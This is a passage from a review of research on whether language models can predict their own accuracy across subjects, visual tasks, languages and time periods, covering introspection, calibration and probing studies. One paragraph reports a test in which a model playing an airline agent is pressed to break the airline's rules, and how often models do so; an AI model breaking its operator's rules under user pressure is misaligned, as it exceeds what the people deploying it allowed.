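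In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. But models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% against 76.5%).

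Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it would predict itself best even with a method that works on any similar model. They asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned. Some of the models differed only in the random seed used in training. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, with no extra benefit when the replies were compared with the model's own probabilities. None of these models had Binder's kind of training, so the result does not overturn his, but it suggests that models lack this ability to introspect by default.

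Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a repeat of the cross-training test in which two 8-billion-parameter models predicted how changes to a prompt would affect answers. Neither had an advantage in predicting itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models. In the experiments of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than one from a different model that gave the same answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) suggests that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this does not show they observe their own processing. This interpretation fits much of this evidence.

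*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) requires both privileged access and a representation of the model's own internal states, beyond the ordinary computation that produces an answer. In their view, Binder's result meets only the first requirement, since the model may run through its answer internally and read off the second letter. They also show that apparent access can easily be an illusion. In two earlier experiments, models had predicted labels that researchers derived from the models' internal activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better. For measuring weak areas, the demand for self-representation matters little, because an accurate report is useful however the model arrives at it. The comparison with input-only classifiers matters a great deal, and it has the same purpose as removing shared difficulty from a domain self-report.

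A model can predict its own answer much more easily than it can predict whether that answer is right. If it is asked how much notice a Danish landlord must give a tenant, it can work out internally that it would answer "three months", but whether that is correct depends on Danish law. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained models to predict their own accuracy. On questions unlike those in the training, the models' confidence matched how consistently they gave the same answer more closely than it matched whether the answer was right.

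Studies of correctness have accordingly found that models have less privileged access to their own abilities. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This comparison is weak evidence, because Llama gets about 78% of such questions right and a predictor that always said "correct" would have done equally well.

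In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Probes on another model's activations generally did about as well as probes on its own. The researchers suspected that a real difference was hidden because models find the same questions hard. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On the questions where only one was right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Part of that advantage may come from selecting these questions, because any sign that the other model will succeed is misleading when only one model is right. But such a sign would itself be private information about that model's success.

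Some evidence from activations suggests that small models hold information about their own factual knowledge that outsiders lack. Moran and Whiting found almost no trace of such information in the outputs of larger models. Neither study measured whole domains.

### What shared difficulty is good for

A model that knows only what all models find hard can still help with many decisions. Kim and Moon simulated a model that passes questions to a stronger system, starting with the kind of task the model is worst at. Ranking the kinds of task by other models' average accuracy scored 0.84, on a scale where a random order scores 0 and the model's true order scores 1. That average also picked the harder of two kinds of task 94% of the time, with each pair weighted by the gap between the two. Shared difficulty also helps with single questions, since a predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on the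 records of eight models was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on each model separately.

Absolute standards are harder to apply using shared difficulty. Suppose a firm lets the model in the four-domain example work unsupervised wherever it gets at least 82% right. Based on Report B, the firm would wrongly trust it with geography and wrongly supervise it in biology. Report C leads to the right decision in all four domains. Shared difficulty also doesn't help a user choose between models. If every model gives some version of Report B, chess is the weakest domain in every report, and the user still doesn't know which model to use for chess.

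If results from other models exist, a user can look them up instead of asking the model. There may be none for a subject like Danish tenancy law. If the model has a general sense of what models find hard, that could then be the best estimate available before testing. It may be better to ask the model about AI models in general than about itself, since Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted higher accuracy when asked about "you".

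## Do models know which subjects and kinds of task they are weak in?

In the second half of 2026, three studies asked models to predict their accuracy in whole domains before answering any test questions. Yin and colleagues named 20 academic subjects from the exam collection MMLU and asked for an expected accuracy in each. Blandfort and Pawar also used MMLU, but described one subject at a time and asked how many of 100 questions the model would get right. Kim and Moon used questions about images. For each kind of task, such as counting objects, they gave the model its name, a one-sentence definition and two example questions with their images. They then asked, in three different wordings, what percentage of 100 new questions the model would answer correctly, and averaged the replies.

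| | Yin and colleagues | Blandfort and Pawar | Kim and Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2026 | October | September | November |
| Models | 18, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 9, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 open and 6 proprietary, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Domains scored | 20 subjects | 23 subjects | 11 kinds of visual task |
| Questions per domain | 25 | 20 | 418 to 2,310 |

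Blandfort and Pawar queried their models between June and August 2026. They ran three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries. Kim and Moon's models are the most recent, but the proprietary ones are not their developers' most capable, and most ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

### Level: weak models claim too much, strong ones too little

In Yin and colleagues' study, 14 of the 18 models described their accuracy better than a constant guess of 50% in every subject would have. That guess was easy to beat because most of the models got over 80% of the questions right, so almost any high number would have been closer. Three of the four models that did worse than the constant guess were small, older ones with accuracies between 42% and 61%, for which 50% is a decent guess.

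The fourth was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which got 93% right but predicted about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Its shape error, which ignores the overall level of the predictions, equals that of a flat profile to three decimals, so it probably predicted the same score for every subject. The request began "Without any interaction history or task outcomes", and the model may have taken this as an instruction to assume it knew nothing. On ten categories from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, the same model predicted 86% on average and scored 86%.

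All ten models with an accuracy above 85% underestimated themselves, and seven of the other eight overestimated themselves. This is partly because a model that gets 95% right has little room to overestimate, but the errors were large. Qwen2.5 7B overestimated itself the most, by 25 points. Its estimates averaged about 86%, and it got 61% right. Claude Opus 4.7's estimates averaged about 68%, and it got 90% right, so a user who picked the more confident of the two would have chosen the less accurate one.

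Adding each model's bias to its accuracy gives its average prediction. Across the 18 models, this average correlates with actual accuracy at only about 0.1, or 0.3 without DeepSeek V4 Pro. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The predictions also did not track improvement between versions. On 15 physics questions from MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 predicted 84% and got 40%, while its successor GPT-5.5 predicted 70% and got all 15 right.

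The image results follow the same pattern. Of the 26 open models that replied in the required format, 23 overestimated themselves. On average, the 26 predicted 84% and scored 72%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, two of the strongest models, predicted 12 and 18 points less than they achieved. Some of the open models, mostly the three from Mistral, predicted 0% for many tasks, often saying wrongly that they could not process images. Excluding those 0% predictions raises the open models' average overestimate from 12 to 16 points.

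GPT-6.1 Terra misjudged its weakest area but predicted its overall accuracy to within about a point. The close overall prediction is limited evidence of self-knowledge, because models often predict scores in the mid-eighties whatever their ability. A model that does so will look well calibrated if its actual accuracy is in that range.

### Order in academic subjects

Yin and colleagues' main scores are weaker evidence of whether models know which subjects are harder for them. The study is mainly about learning from user feedback, so each model answered questions in 50 sessions of 50 turns, and the researchers compared its predictions with its results in each session. Because those 50 questions covered 20 subjects, the study's figure for a model's true accuracy in a subject is based on only two or three questions.

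Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will get 90% of biology questions right, and each session contains two of them. It will score 100% in 81% of sessions, 50% in 18% and 0% in 1%, so its prediction misses the session score by 16 points on average. A prediction of 100% would miss by only 10. A strong model therefore does better under this scoring method by overstating its accuracy.

Combining a model's sessions removes much of this noise. GPT-5.5's shape error drops from 0.11 to 0.04, so more than half of its apparent error came from the small samples. On the combined results, a flat profile has a lower shape error than the model's own profile for 12 of the 18 models, and the two tie for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other five models' own profiles beat the flat one, each by less than 0.01.

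The 12 may still have had the subjects in the right order, because shape error also penalises exaggerating the differences between subjects. For example, a model that scores 90% and 80% in two subjects but predicts 95% and 65% has the order right, yet its shape error is 0.10, compared with 0.05 for a flat profile.

A correlation isn't affected by predictions that are too high or low overall, or that exaggerate the differences between subjects, so Blandfort and Pawar's results are a cleaner test of whether models know which subjects they are weaker in. Over the 23 subjects, the correlation between a model's predictions and its own measured accuracy averaged +0.06. When the other models' average accuracy was used in place of the model's predictions, the correlation was +0.83. So some subjects are reliably harder than others for nearly every model, and the models' predictions barely reflected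 this.

Models predicted their accuracy by subject better when they saw the actual test questions. The researchers showed each model these questions one at a time and asked for its chance of answering each correctly. Averaged by subject, as described earlier, these estimates correlated with measured accuracy at +0.43. A subject's name or description apparently gives a model little information about the exam questions. Making the model choose which of two subjects it would do better in also helped, with a correlation of +0.29. Other wordings may help too. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that a model's rating of the effort a question took often predicted failure better than its confidence did, though they tested single questions and not whole subjects.

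Models may struggle to identify their weak subjects partly because what is hard for them differs from what is hard for people. Yin and colleagues ranked the 20 subjects by accuracy for three of their models. In all three rankings, "global facts" was among the seven weakest subjects, while clinical knowledge and college biology were among the six strongest. Most people would probably guess the reverse, and a model that learned about difficulty from human writing might do the same.

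A prediction can turn out wrong because of how the answers are marked. In another of Yin and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted it would score 80% at sorting words alphabetically and scored 0 out of 15, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93%. The test checked whether each response contained the exact text of the reference answer, so a correctly sorted list with different punctuation may well have been marked wrong.

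### Order in visual tasks

Kim and Moon compared seven kinds of task in pairs. The open models' predictions identified the harder task in 52% of cases, barely better than a coin toss, while other models' average accuracy identified it in 94%. No open model's predictions did as well as that average, and the more accurate models did no better than the less accurate ones.

Forcing a choice had helped with academic subjects but gave worse results here. When asked which of two kinds of task they would do better on, the open models chose correctly in only 42% of cases. In each of the ten pairs with the largest gaps, more models chose the task they were worse at than the one they were better at. Two thirds of all replies named whichever task came first in the prompt, but each pair appeared in both orders, so this bias can only pull the result toward 50%. A score below 50% therefore suggests that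 the models systematically misjudge which tasks are hard. The evidence is not conclusive, because the score rose to 45%, within the range of chance, when the examples appeared without their images.

The mistaken belief seems to be that reasoning is easier for them than seeing. On average, the models predicted that they would do 7 points better on reasoning tasks, such as visual mathematics and college-level questions, than on perception tasks, such as counting and reading text. In fact they did 10 points better on perception. The open model GLM-4.6V-Flash, which Kim and Moon selected as typical, shows how far off the predictions can be (all figures are percentages):

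| | Predicted | Actual | Other models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 82 | 89 | 84 |
| Spatial relations | 80 | 88 | 86 |
| Reading text | 98 | 81 | 72 |
| Finding details in large images | 82 | 76 | 66 |
| College-level questions | 88 | 57 | 58 |
| Visual mathematics | 82 | 52 | 57 |

The model predicted that it would do slightly better at visual mathematics than at spatial relations, but it scored 36 points lower. A prediction based only on how other models perform would have avoided that mistake.

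These models were most overconfident about reasoning. Kim and Moon point out that a model may not notice when it misperceives an image, but unnoticed errors would make models too confident about perception. A belief absorbed from text is a more likely cause, though nobody has tested this. People have written a great deal about language models' reasoning, and for years they correctly described these models as unable to see. The 0% answers from Mistral's models look like an extreme case of the outdated belief that they cannot see.

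The figure of 52% depends partly on the two examples in the prompt. The models picked the harder task in 58–68% of cases with four other sets of examples, and in 62% when a single prompt listed all the kinds of task. These results are better than chance but far below 94%. Asking about "a typical vision-language model" predicted the model's own order slightly better than asking about the model itself (59% against 52%). The models seem to have a little information about what is hard for such systems in general, but apply it poorly to themselves.

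Among the proprietary models, only Claude Haiku 5.5 beat the other models' average, picking the harder task in 85% of cases against 70%. But when it had to choose directly between two tasks, it was right only 49% of the time. Reasoning before predicting may help somewhat. When Kim and Moon reran two open models with reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B improved from 64% to 78%. Qwen3.8 27B rose from 21% to 56%, going from getting the order mostly backwards to doing about as well as chance.

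These errors would affect which tasks a model hands off. In the simulation described earlier, a model passes its weakest kinds of task to a stronger system. When tasks were ranked by the open models' own predictions, the average score was 0.02, where 0 is a random order and 1 is the true order. Individual models scored from −0.81 to 0.94, so a few would have passed on nearly the right tasks, while others would have passed on mostly the tasks they were best at.

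### Blurred images and crowded ones

Kim and Moon also asked models to predict how far accuracy would fall as changes to the images, such as increasing blur, made a kind of task harder. They showed the models three example questions at each level of difficulty and compared the predicted fall with the actual one.

When counting objects in photographs containing 1 to 50 of them, all 27 open models predicted a smaller drop in accuracy than they showed as the number rose. For 21–50 objects, 22 of the models predicted an accuracy within 5 points of their prediction for 1–3. Blur produced the opposite error. Nearly all the open models predicted that their accuracy would fall, but 23 of 25 predicted too large a fall, often to zero, even though accuracy on multiple-choice questions falls only to the level of guessing. Lowering all of a model's predictions by the same amount would therefore not correct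 both errors.

Proprietary models predicted their own drops in accuracy better than open models did. Over blur and three other kinds of image damage, the predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 2 and 3 points further from the truth than a prediction based on other models' average drop. For the open models, the difference was 15 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5's predictions of its counting results were also much more accurate than predictions based on other models' results, because its accuracy fell far less than theirs as the number of objects rose. This is one of the few cases in the three studies where a model's predictions about itself were clearly more useful than other models' results.

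For open models, the errors make it hard to save money by using smaller images. Kim and Moon simulated a user who sets a limit on lost accuracy and lets the model choose the cheapest image that stays within that limit. Choices based on the models' own predictions lost 7.8 points of accuracy compared with the best choice, while choices based on the average drop in accuracy of other models lost 1.0 point.

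### Own pattern: little to know in one case, little known in the other

Academic subjects are a poor test of whether a model knows its own particular strengths and weaknesses, because only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy between subjects is specific to a model. By Blandfort and Pawar's formula, other models' average accuracy therefore correlates with a model's own accuracy at √0.96, or 98%, of the highest level the noisy measurements allow. Perfect self-knowledge would have raised the correlation only from 0.83 to about 0.85.

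A model could know exactly where it differs from other models, and nothing else, and still score only about 0.17. With 23 subjects, chance alone typically shifts a single correlation by about 0.2, and averaging over 12 entries removes only part of that noise. The result of +0.06 is therefore good evidence that models do not know the order of subjects, which they could mostly have learned from other models' results, but weak evidence about whether they know where they differ from other models.

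The same limit applies to the control question about "capable AI agents in general". When the model saw only a description of the subject, its answers to this question correlated with its measured accuracy at +0.10, compared with +0.06 for its answers about itself. When it saw the exact questions, the correlations were +0.40 and +0.43. These are practically the same, but where models differ so little, even a model that knew itself perfectly would give nearly the same answer about itself as about AI agents in general.

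Blandfort and Pawar's other tests, which concern conduct, left more for a model to know about itself, because up to about 97% of the reliable variation in such tests was specific to the model. In one test, a model plays an airline's customer service agent while a simulated customer presses it to break the rules. Models' predictions of how often they would break the rules in different kinds of case had a correlation of only +0.01 with their behaviour, though that figure rests on just seven kinds of case. Across all nine tests, self-reports did not measurably improve predictions based on other models' behaviour (partial correlation +0.04, 95% interval −0.06 to +0.14). This makes it less likely that models have detailed knowledge of their weak subjects that MMLU failed to reveal, although knowing how one behaves under pressure is different from knowing what one is good at.

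Visual tasks are the better test of competence, because models differ more on them. The open models' predictions had an average partial correlation of +0.12 with their own strengths and weaknesses (interval −0.03 to +0.28). Using predictions that other models had made about themselves instead gave −0.01, so the open models may have a little self-knowledge. But the correlation for their own predictions fell to between +0.02 and +0.05 with the four other sets of examples. The partial correlation was −0.03 for GPT-6 Luna and −0.45 for GPT-6.1 Terra, though with only eleven kinds of task, a single model's figure can be far from zero by chance.

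Compared with the average model, some models lean toward perception and others toward reasoning. This is the broadest difference between models, yet only 14 of the 26 open models correctly predicted which way they leaned, about as many as would be expected by chance.

Kim and Moon varied the example questions so that the model had earlier answered both, one or neither of them correctly. The models' average prediction was 84% in all three cases. A person who had just failed two sample questions would normally lower their estimate, but these models apparently either did not try the examples or did not use the results. Trying them could have provided useful information, because the probabilities that models assign to their answers once they start solving partly follow their own strengths and weaknesses.

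## Do models know which languages they handle badly?

A model can list a language among those it can use, and write text that is recognisably in that language, but still do practical tasks in it badly. For example, it might list Welsh and write a paragraph that is plainly Welsh, yet misread a Welsh tenancy agreement.

### What models claim

Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, compared the languages five models claim to support with the languages they can write. They asked each model to list its supported languages, using 20 English wordings of the same request. The model then had to write a sentence in every language it had listed, and GlotLID, a language-identification program, checked whether the sentence was in that language. For each language that passed this check at least once, the researchers also asked about it by name (for example, "Can you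 write or speak Welsh?") and accepted only yes or no.

| | On all 20 lists | On at least one list | Confirmed by GlotLID | Said yes when asked by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 187 | 134 | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 187 | 140 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 18 | 17 | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 183 | 134 | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7 | 41 | 35 | 70% |

Mukherjee and colleagues report that the number of languages Llama 4 Maverick listed ranged from 1 to 183 depending on the wording of the question, and English was the only language on every list. One very short list can reduce the overlap to a single language, so the first column reflects a model's worst reply more than its typical one. But a user normally asks only once and can't tell whether the reply is typical.

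The length of a model's list of claimed languages is also a poor guide to its ability. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the shortest list, but in a test of longer writing in 141 languages, it was the best at staying in the requested language when that language had very few resources. It did so 89% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for Llama 4 Maverick.

GlotLID checks only which language a text is in, so clumsy or meaningless text can pass. It also rejects good text. On samples whose language was known, it gave the exact code only 81% of the time, partly because it sometimes labels a dialect with a different code. GlotLID removed 53 of GPT-5.4's 187 languages. If it always fails on the same languages, those failures alone would account for about 35 of the 53.

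The yes/no scores cover only languages in which the model had written an identifiable sentence, so a model that always says yes would score 100%. GPT-5.4's score of 99.5% is therefore no evidence that it knows its limits. Llama 4 Maverick's score is more informative, because the model answered no for more than a third of the languages in which it had passed that check.

Some of the contradictions that the researchers report are weaker than they look. Llama 4 Maverick denied that it could write or speak Welsh, then correctly translated "Wyt ti'n byw yma?" as "Do you live here?" But translating into English only requires reading Welsh. GPT-5.4 denied knowing Tagalog when the question used a database code, Q34057, instead of the language's name.

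The researchers then gave the models four kinds of tasks in 203 languages: writing short stories, talking with a language learner, translating to and from English, and writing Python code. The models typically attempted more than 94% of the requests, and often more than 98%, but did much worse on quality. GPT-5.4, the best translator, scored only 35 out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation when translating from English. Depending on the model, 59–86% of the programs worked.

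The story and translation prompts included an instruction to reply "unable to perform this task" if the model could not do it. The conversation and code prompts, as printed, did not, so those results are weaker evidence that models fail to decline when they should. Refusing isn't always the best response, since many users would prefer a rough translation with a warning to no translation. Mukherjee and colleagues call their work a position piece, arguing that developers should design models for many languages from the start. They show clearly that models' claims are unstable, but they never asked models how well they would do in each language.

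### How far accuracy differs between languages

A model can do better in Catalan than in English, though many people assume that models are best in English and worst in languages with little text. For *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave models and native speakers short comprehension questions in 12 languages. One item reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native speakers got 94–98% right in every language. GPT-4o got 94% in Spanish, 92% in Catalan, 82% in English and 59% in Japanese. Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 also did worst in Japanese, where DeepSeek-V3 got 51%, about what guessing would give on yes/no questions.

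Japanese has far more text online than Catalan, so a model that ranked its languages by the amount of text would get this order badly wrong. All three models are more than a year old, and the gaps may have narrowed since.

More recently, Du, Nguyen and colleagues tested 25 open "decision models" (*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, 2026). These models are trained to choose among fixed options and give each one a probability, for example when deciding whether a message is harmful. They were asked the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Every model was less accurate in each of the other languages than in English, by an average of 3.5 percentage points.

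The losses depended heavily on which general-purpose model the developers had started from. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14–18 points, while the other 17 lost 3–6. Language accounted for 60% of the variation in accuracy loss, and particular combinations of language and starting model accounted for another 30%. A model therefore has much more to know about its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses across languages than across academic subjects.

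A test can hide these losses if a language model translated the questions. Du and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same questions, and the models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. On one reading test, the models' deficit in Tamil was 15 points with human translations and 6 with machine translations. The machine translations probably stay closer to the English wording. A developer who relies on machine translations may conclude that a model has no weak languages.

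Exams written for people avoid this problem. *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* (Lothritz and Cabot, 2025) gave 45 models official exams in Luxembourgish, a language with about 600,000 speakers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 92% on the beginners' exam and 69% on the most advanced one. Most models did worst on grammar. Vocabulary was usually their best category, but within it they did worse on idioms and on native words they could not infer from related languages. Exam scores also helped predict how well a model would write headlines and short descriptions. For a language with an official exam, the scores are a much better guide to a model's ability than asking the model.

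### Confidence falls, but not far enough

A model's confidence would reveal its weak languages if it fell as much as its accuracy did. In the models that Du and colleagues tested, confidence fell about half as much. The last column below shows what happens when a user sets a confidence threshold that gives 95% accuracy on accepted answers in English, then applies it to other languages.

| | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
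|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 5% to 10%. Confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones less well, with the area under the curve falling from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil. Setting a new threshold with 500 marked questions per language restores about 95% accuracy, but the user then accepts only 60% of the Tamil answers, compared with 85% in English.

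Confidence ranks the languages nearly correctly but understates the differences between them. Across the 13 languages, the average fall in confidence correlates with the average fall in accuracy at 0.97. Confidence also partly reflects how the models differ, since in Tamil it fell by about 10 points in models built on Qwen3.8 and by 2.5 in those built on Gemma 4. Averaging over 25 models removes a lot of noise, though, so any single model would probably rank its languages less well.

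The special training that decision models receive may cause some of this. Before that training, Gemma 4's accuracy was 2.8 points lower outside English than in English, while its confidence was 0.2 higher.

Some general-purpose models are underconfident in languages other than English, while others are overconfident. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on human-translated exam questions in 15 languages. They grouped answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For LLaMA3, the gap was 5 points in English and averaged 23 in the other languages, where the model was mostly underconfident. Aya, which was built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Qwen3, trained on text in 119 languages, had nearly the same gap in English (12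 points) as in the others (14). A user therefore can't correct for these errors by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's confidence in languages other than English.

Training a model to follow instructions can raise its confidence in languages that the training didn't include. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three small models on instruction data that contained no Yoruba. The models' confidence on Yoruba questions rose while their accuracy stayed the same. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty in the right answer, reduced the problem and barely changed accuracy. The training that makes models pleasant to use in English may therefore hide their weakness in other languages.

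All these results use probabilities that the models assign to fixed options, which users rarely see. There is less evidence on the confidence that models express in words, and it is mixed. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 18% of the answers that GPT-4o phrased with strong certainty in Mandarin were wrong, compared with 11% in English. When models in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) judged how hard texts were to read, they stated slightly lower confidence for texts in other languages than for English ones (0.77 against 0.81), and lower accuracy did not fully explain the difference. But their confidence ratings, on a scale of 1 to 9, rarely fell below 7, even for Greek textbooks, whose difficulty they judged poorly.

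Differences in confidence between languages may also have little practical use. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that passes a small model's least confident answers to a larger model, in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The share of questions passed on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Yet passing on the same share from every language gave nearly the same overall accuracy, so the small models' lower confidence in some languages was little guide to where they needed help. On knowledge questions, low confidence was hardly better than chance at finding mistakes that the larger model would correct (an area under the ROC curve of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance). The small models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

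### A signal that languages share

Models may hold better information about what they know than their confidence conveys. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025), Xiao, Chan and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba looked for this information by probing models' internal activations. One of their datasets, in eight languages including Khmer and Lao, pairs sound questions, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?", with questions that rest on a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" Others use invented entities or false statements.

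A language model processes text in a series of layers, each transforming the previous layer's activations. For every layer and language, the researchers trained a probe to tell the two kinds of question apart, then tested it on the other languages. Probes carried over to other languages worst in the early layers and best in the middle to upper-middle ones. In Qwen2.5-7B they carried over best in the 19th layer, where a probe trained on English was right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer.

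Much of the remaining difference between languages turned out to be a simple shift. Suppose *x* is the activation for a Khmer question, written as a list of numbers, and *μ*ₖ and *μ*ₑ are the average activations for the same set of questions in Khmer and English. *Mean shifting* moves the Khmer question by the difference between the averages, after which the English probe can read it:

*x*′ = *x* + (*μ*ₑ − *μ*ₖ)

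*Linear projection* also allows for rotation and stretching. It multiplies *x* by a table of numbers *W*, chosen so that the Khmer activations *X*ₖ land as close as possible to the English ones *X*ₑ:

*x*′ = *xW*, where *W* minimises ‖*X*ₑ − *X*ₖ*W*‖²

The researchers call both methods training-free because neither the model nor the probe needs further training. They require only the same questions in both languages, with no labels for the Khmer ones. Mean shifting helped a great deal, and linear projection made probes trained on another language nearly as accurate as probes trained on the language itself. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the best probe for Khmer was one trained on Malay and used after projection, which scored 88%.

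However, this study calls a question "unknown" when the question is faulty. A question about Google releasing ChatGPT is faulty for every model and in every language, so the probes could succeed without any information about what this model has learned. They also can't show whether the signal distinguishes a fact the model can recall in English from one it can recall only in Khmer.

The researchers argue that models underuse the signal when they answer. When a hint warned that the premise might be false, Qwen2.5-7B's score on false-premise questions in Vietnamese rose from 20% to 44%. But the hint gives the model information it was supposed to have already. The comparison also covered only false-premise questions, so it doesn't show how often the hint would make the model reject sound ones.

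Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, address the question more directly, because their probe predicts whether the model's own answer is correct. They trained it on Qwen3 8B's answers to French questions and applied it unchanged to other languages. On one set of questions, the area under the curve was 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English. The signal again came mostly from the middle layers. The probe's calibration was much less predictable, holding steady in some languages and worsening sharply in others. A probe trained on French answers can therefore help decide which Polish answers to trust, but it can't reliably estimate how many are right.

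### Not knowing a fact, or not being able to say it

When a model answers a Marathi question wrongly, it may never have learned the fact, it may be unable to recall the fact when asked in Marathi, or it may recall the answer but be unable to express it in Marathi. *PolyFact* (2026) gives an example of the third problem in Spanish. On a question whose answer is "Londres", the model ranked "London" highly in its later layers but ranked "Londres" far lower.

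In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is by having two 8-billion-parameter models, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, translate single words from three languages into 36. They decoded the middle layers as if each were the last, and checked whether the right concept appeared there in some other language. If it did but the final answer was wrong, they counted the error as a failure of expression. These failures made up more than half of all errors in 65% of the language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1, and their share was especially high when the target language had few resources. The test was lenient, since a correct word in any layer and any language was enough. With Telugu input, Aya-23 rarely found the concept at all, which suggests that it had not understood the word.

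Larger models have often learned a fact but recall it less consistently outside the language they learned it in. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) used questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. Gemini 2.5 Flash learned from Hindi text that the organisation Kreeda Bharti began in 1992, but it often gives a wrong year when asked in Hebrew. Its Hebrew answers still cluster around the right year, which would be unlikely if it were guessing at random. When the researchers averaged ten answers per question, the averages in the two languages were practically indistinguishable for about 90% of questions. That figure includes questions on which the languages never disagreed, so it is not the share of the accuracy gap between languages that inconsistent recall explains. Combining repeated answers narrowed the gap by up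 to 12 points.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gaber and colleagues, whose models hardly used facts from one language in another. But those models were far smaller, and the researchers knew exactly which language each invented fact had appeared in. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) attributes much of the gap between languages to differences in script rather than language. A little extra training recovered some of the missing answers, so the models must already have held those facts.

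An honest self-report would differ in each case. If a model can recall facts about Indian sports organisations only when asked in Hindi, "I know little about Indian sports organisations" may be true in Hebrew and false in Hindi, so the model has to specify the language as well as the subject. A model that can't express what it knows should offer to answer in English, and one with unsteady recall should suggest asking several times. Users can't tell from low confidence alone which remedy to try.

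If a model misunderstands a question, its confidence may apply to a different question from the one the user asked. It could still warn the user if it believed that its Telugu was generally poor, but the lists that Mukherjee and colleagues collected suggest that models hold such beliefs only weakly.

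## Do models know which time periods their knowledge covers?

Most developers publish a *knowledge cutoff*, the date when a model's knowledge ends, so a model's claims about which time periods it knows are easier to check than its claims about subjects or languages. A user can compare three dates: the *developer-stated cutoff*, the *self-reported cutoff* that the model gives when asked, and the *measured cutoff*, after which its accuracy on questions about dated events falls. These dates often differ by months, and sometimes by two years or more.

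An outdated answer can look just like a current one. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The EU had made that level its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. The model relied on older, less protective US standards and did not indicate that its information might be out of date.

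### Why a cutoff is not a single date

A model's knowledge of one source can end years before its knowledge of another. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, therefore introduced the *effective cutoff*, the date of the version of a source that a model fits best. They took about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version they measured the model's *perplexity*, which is lower the better the model predicts the text:

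perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*)

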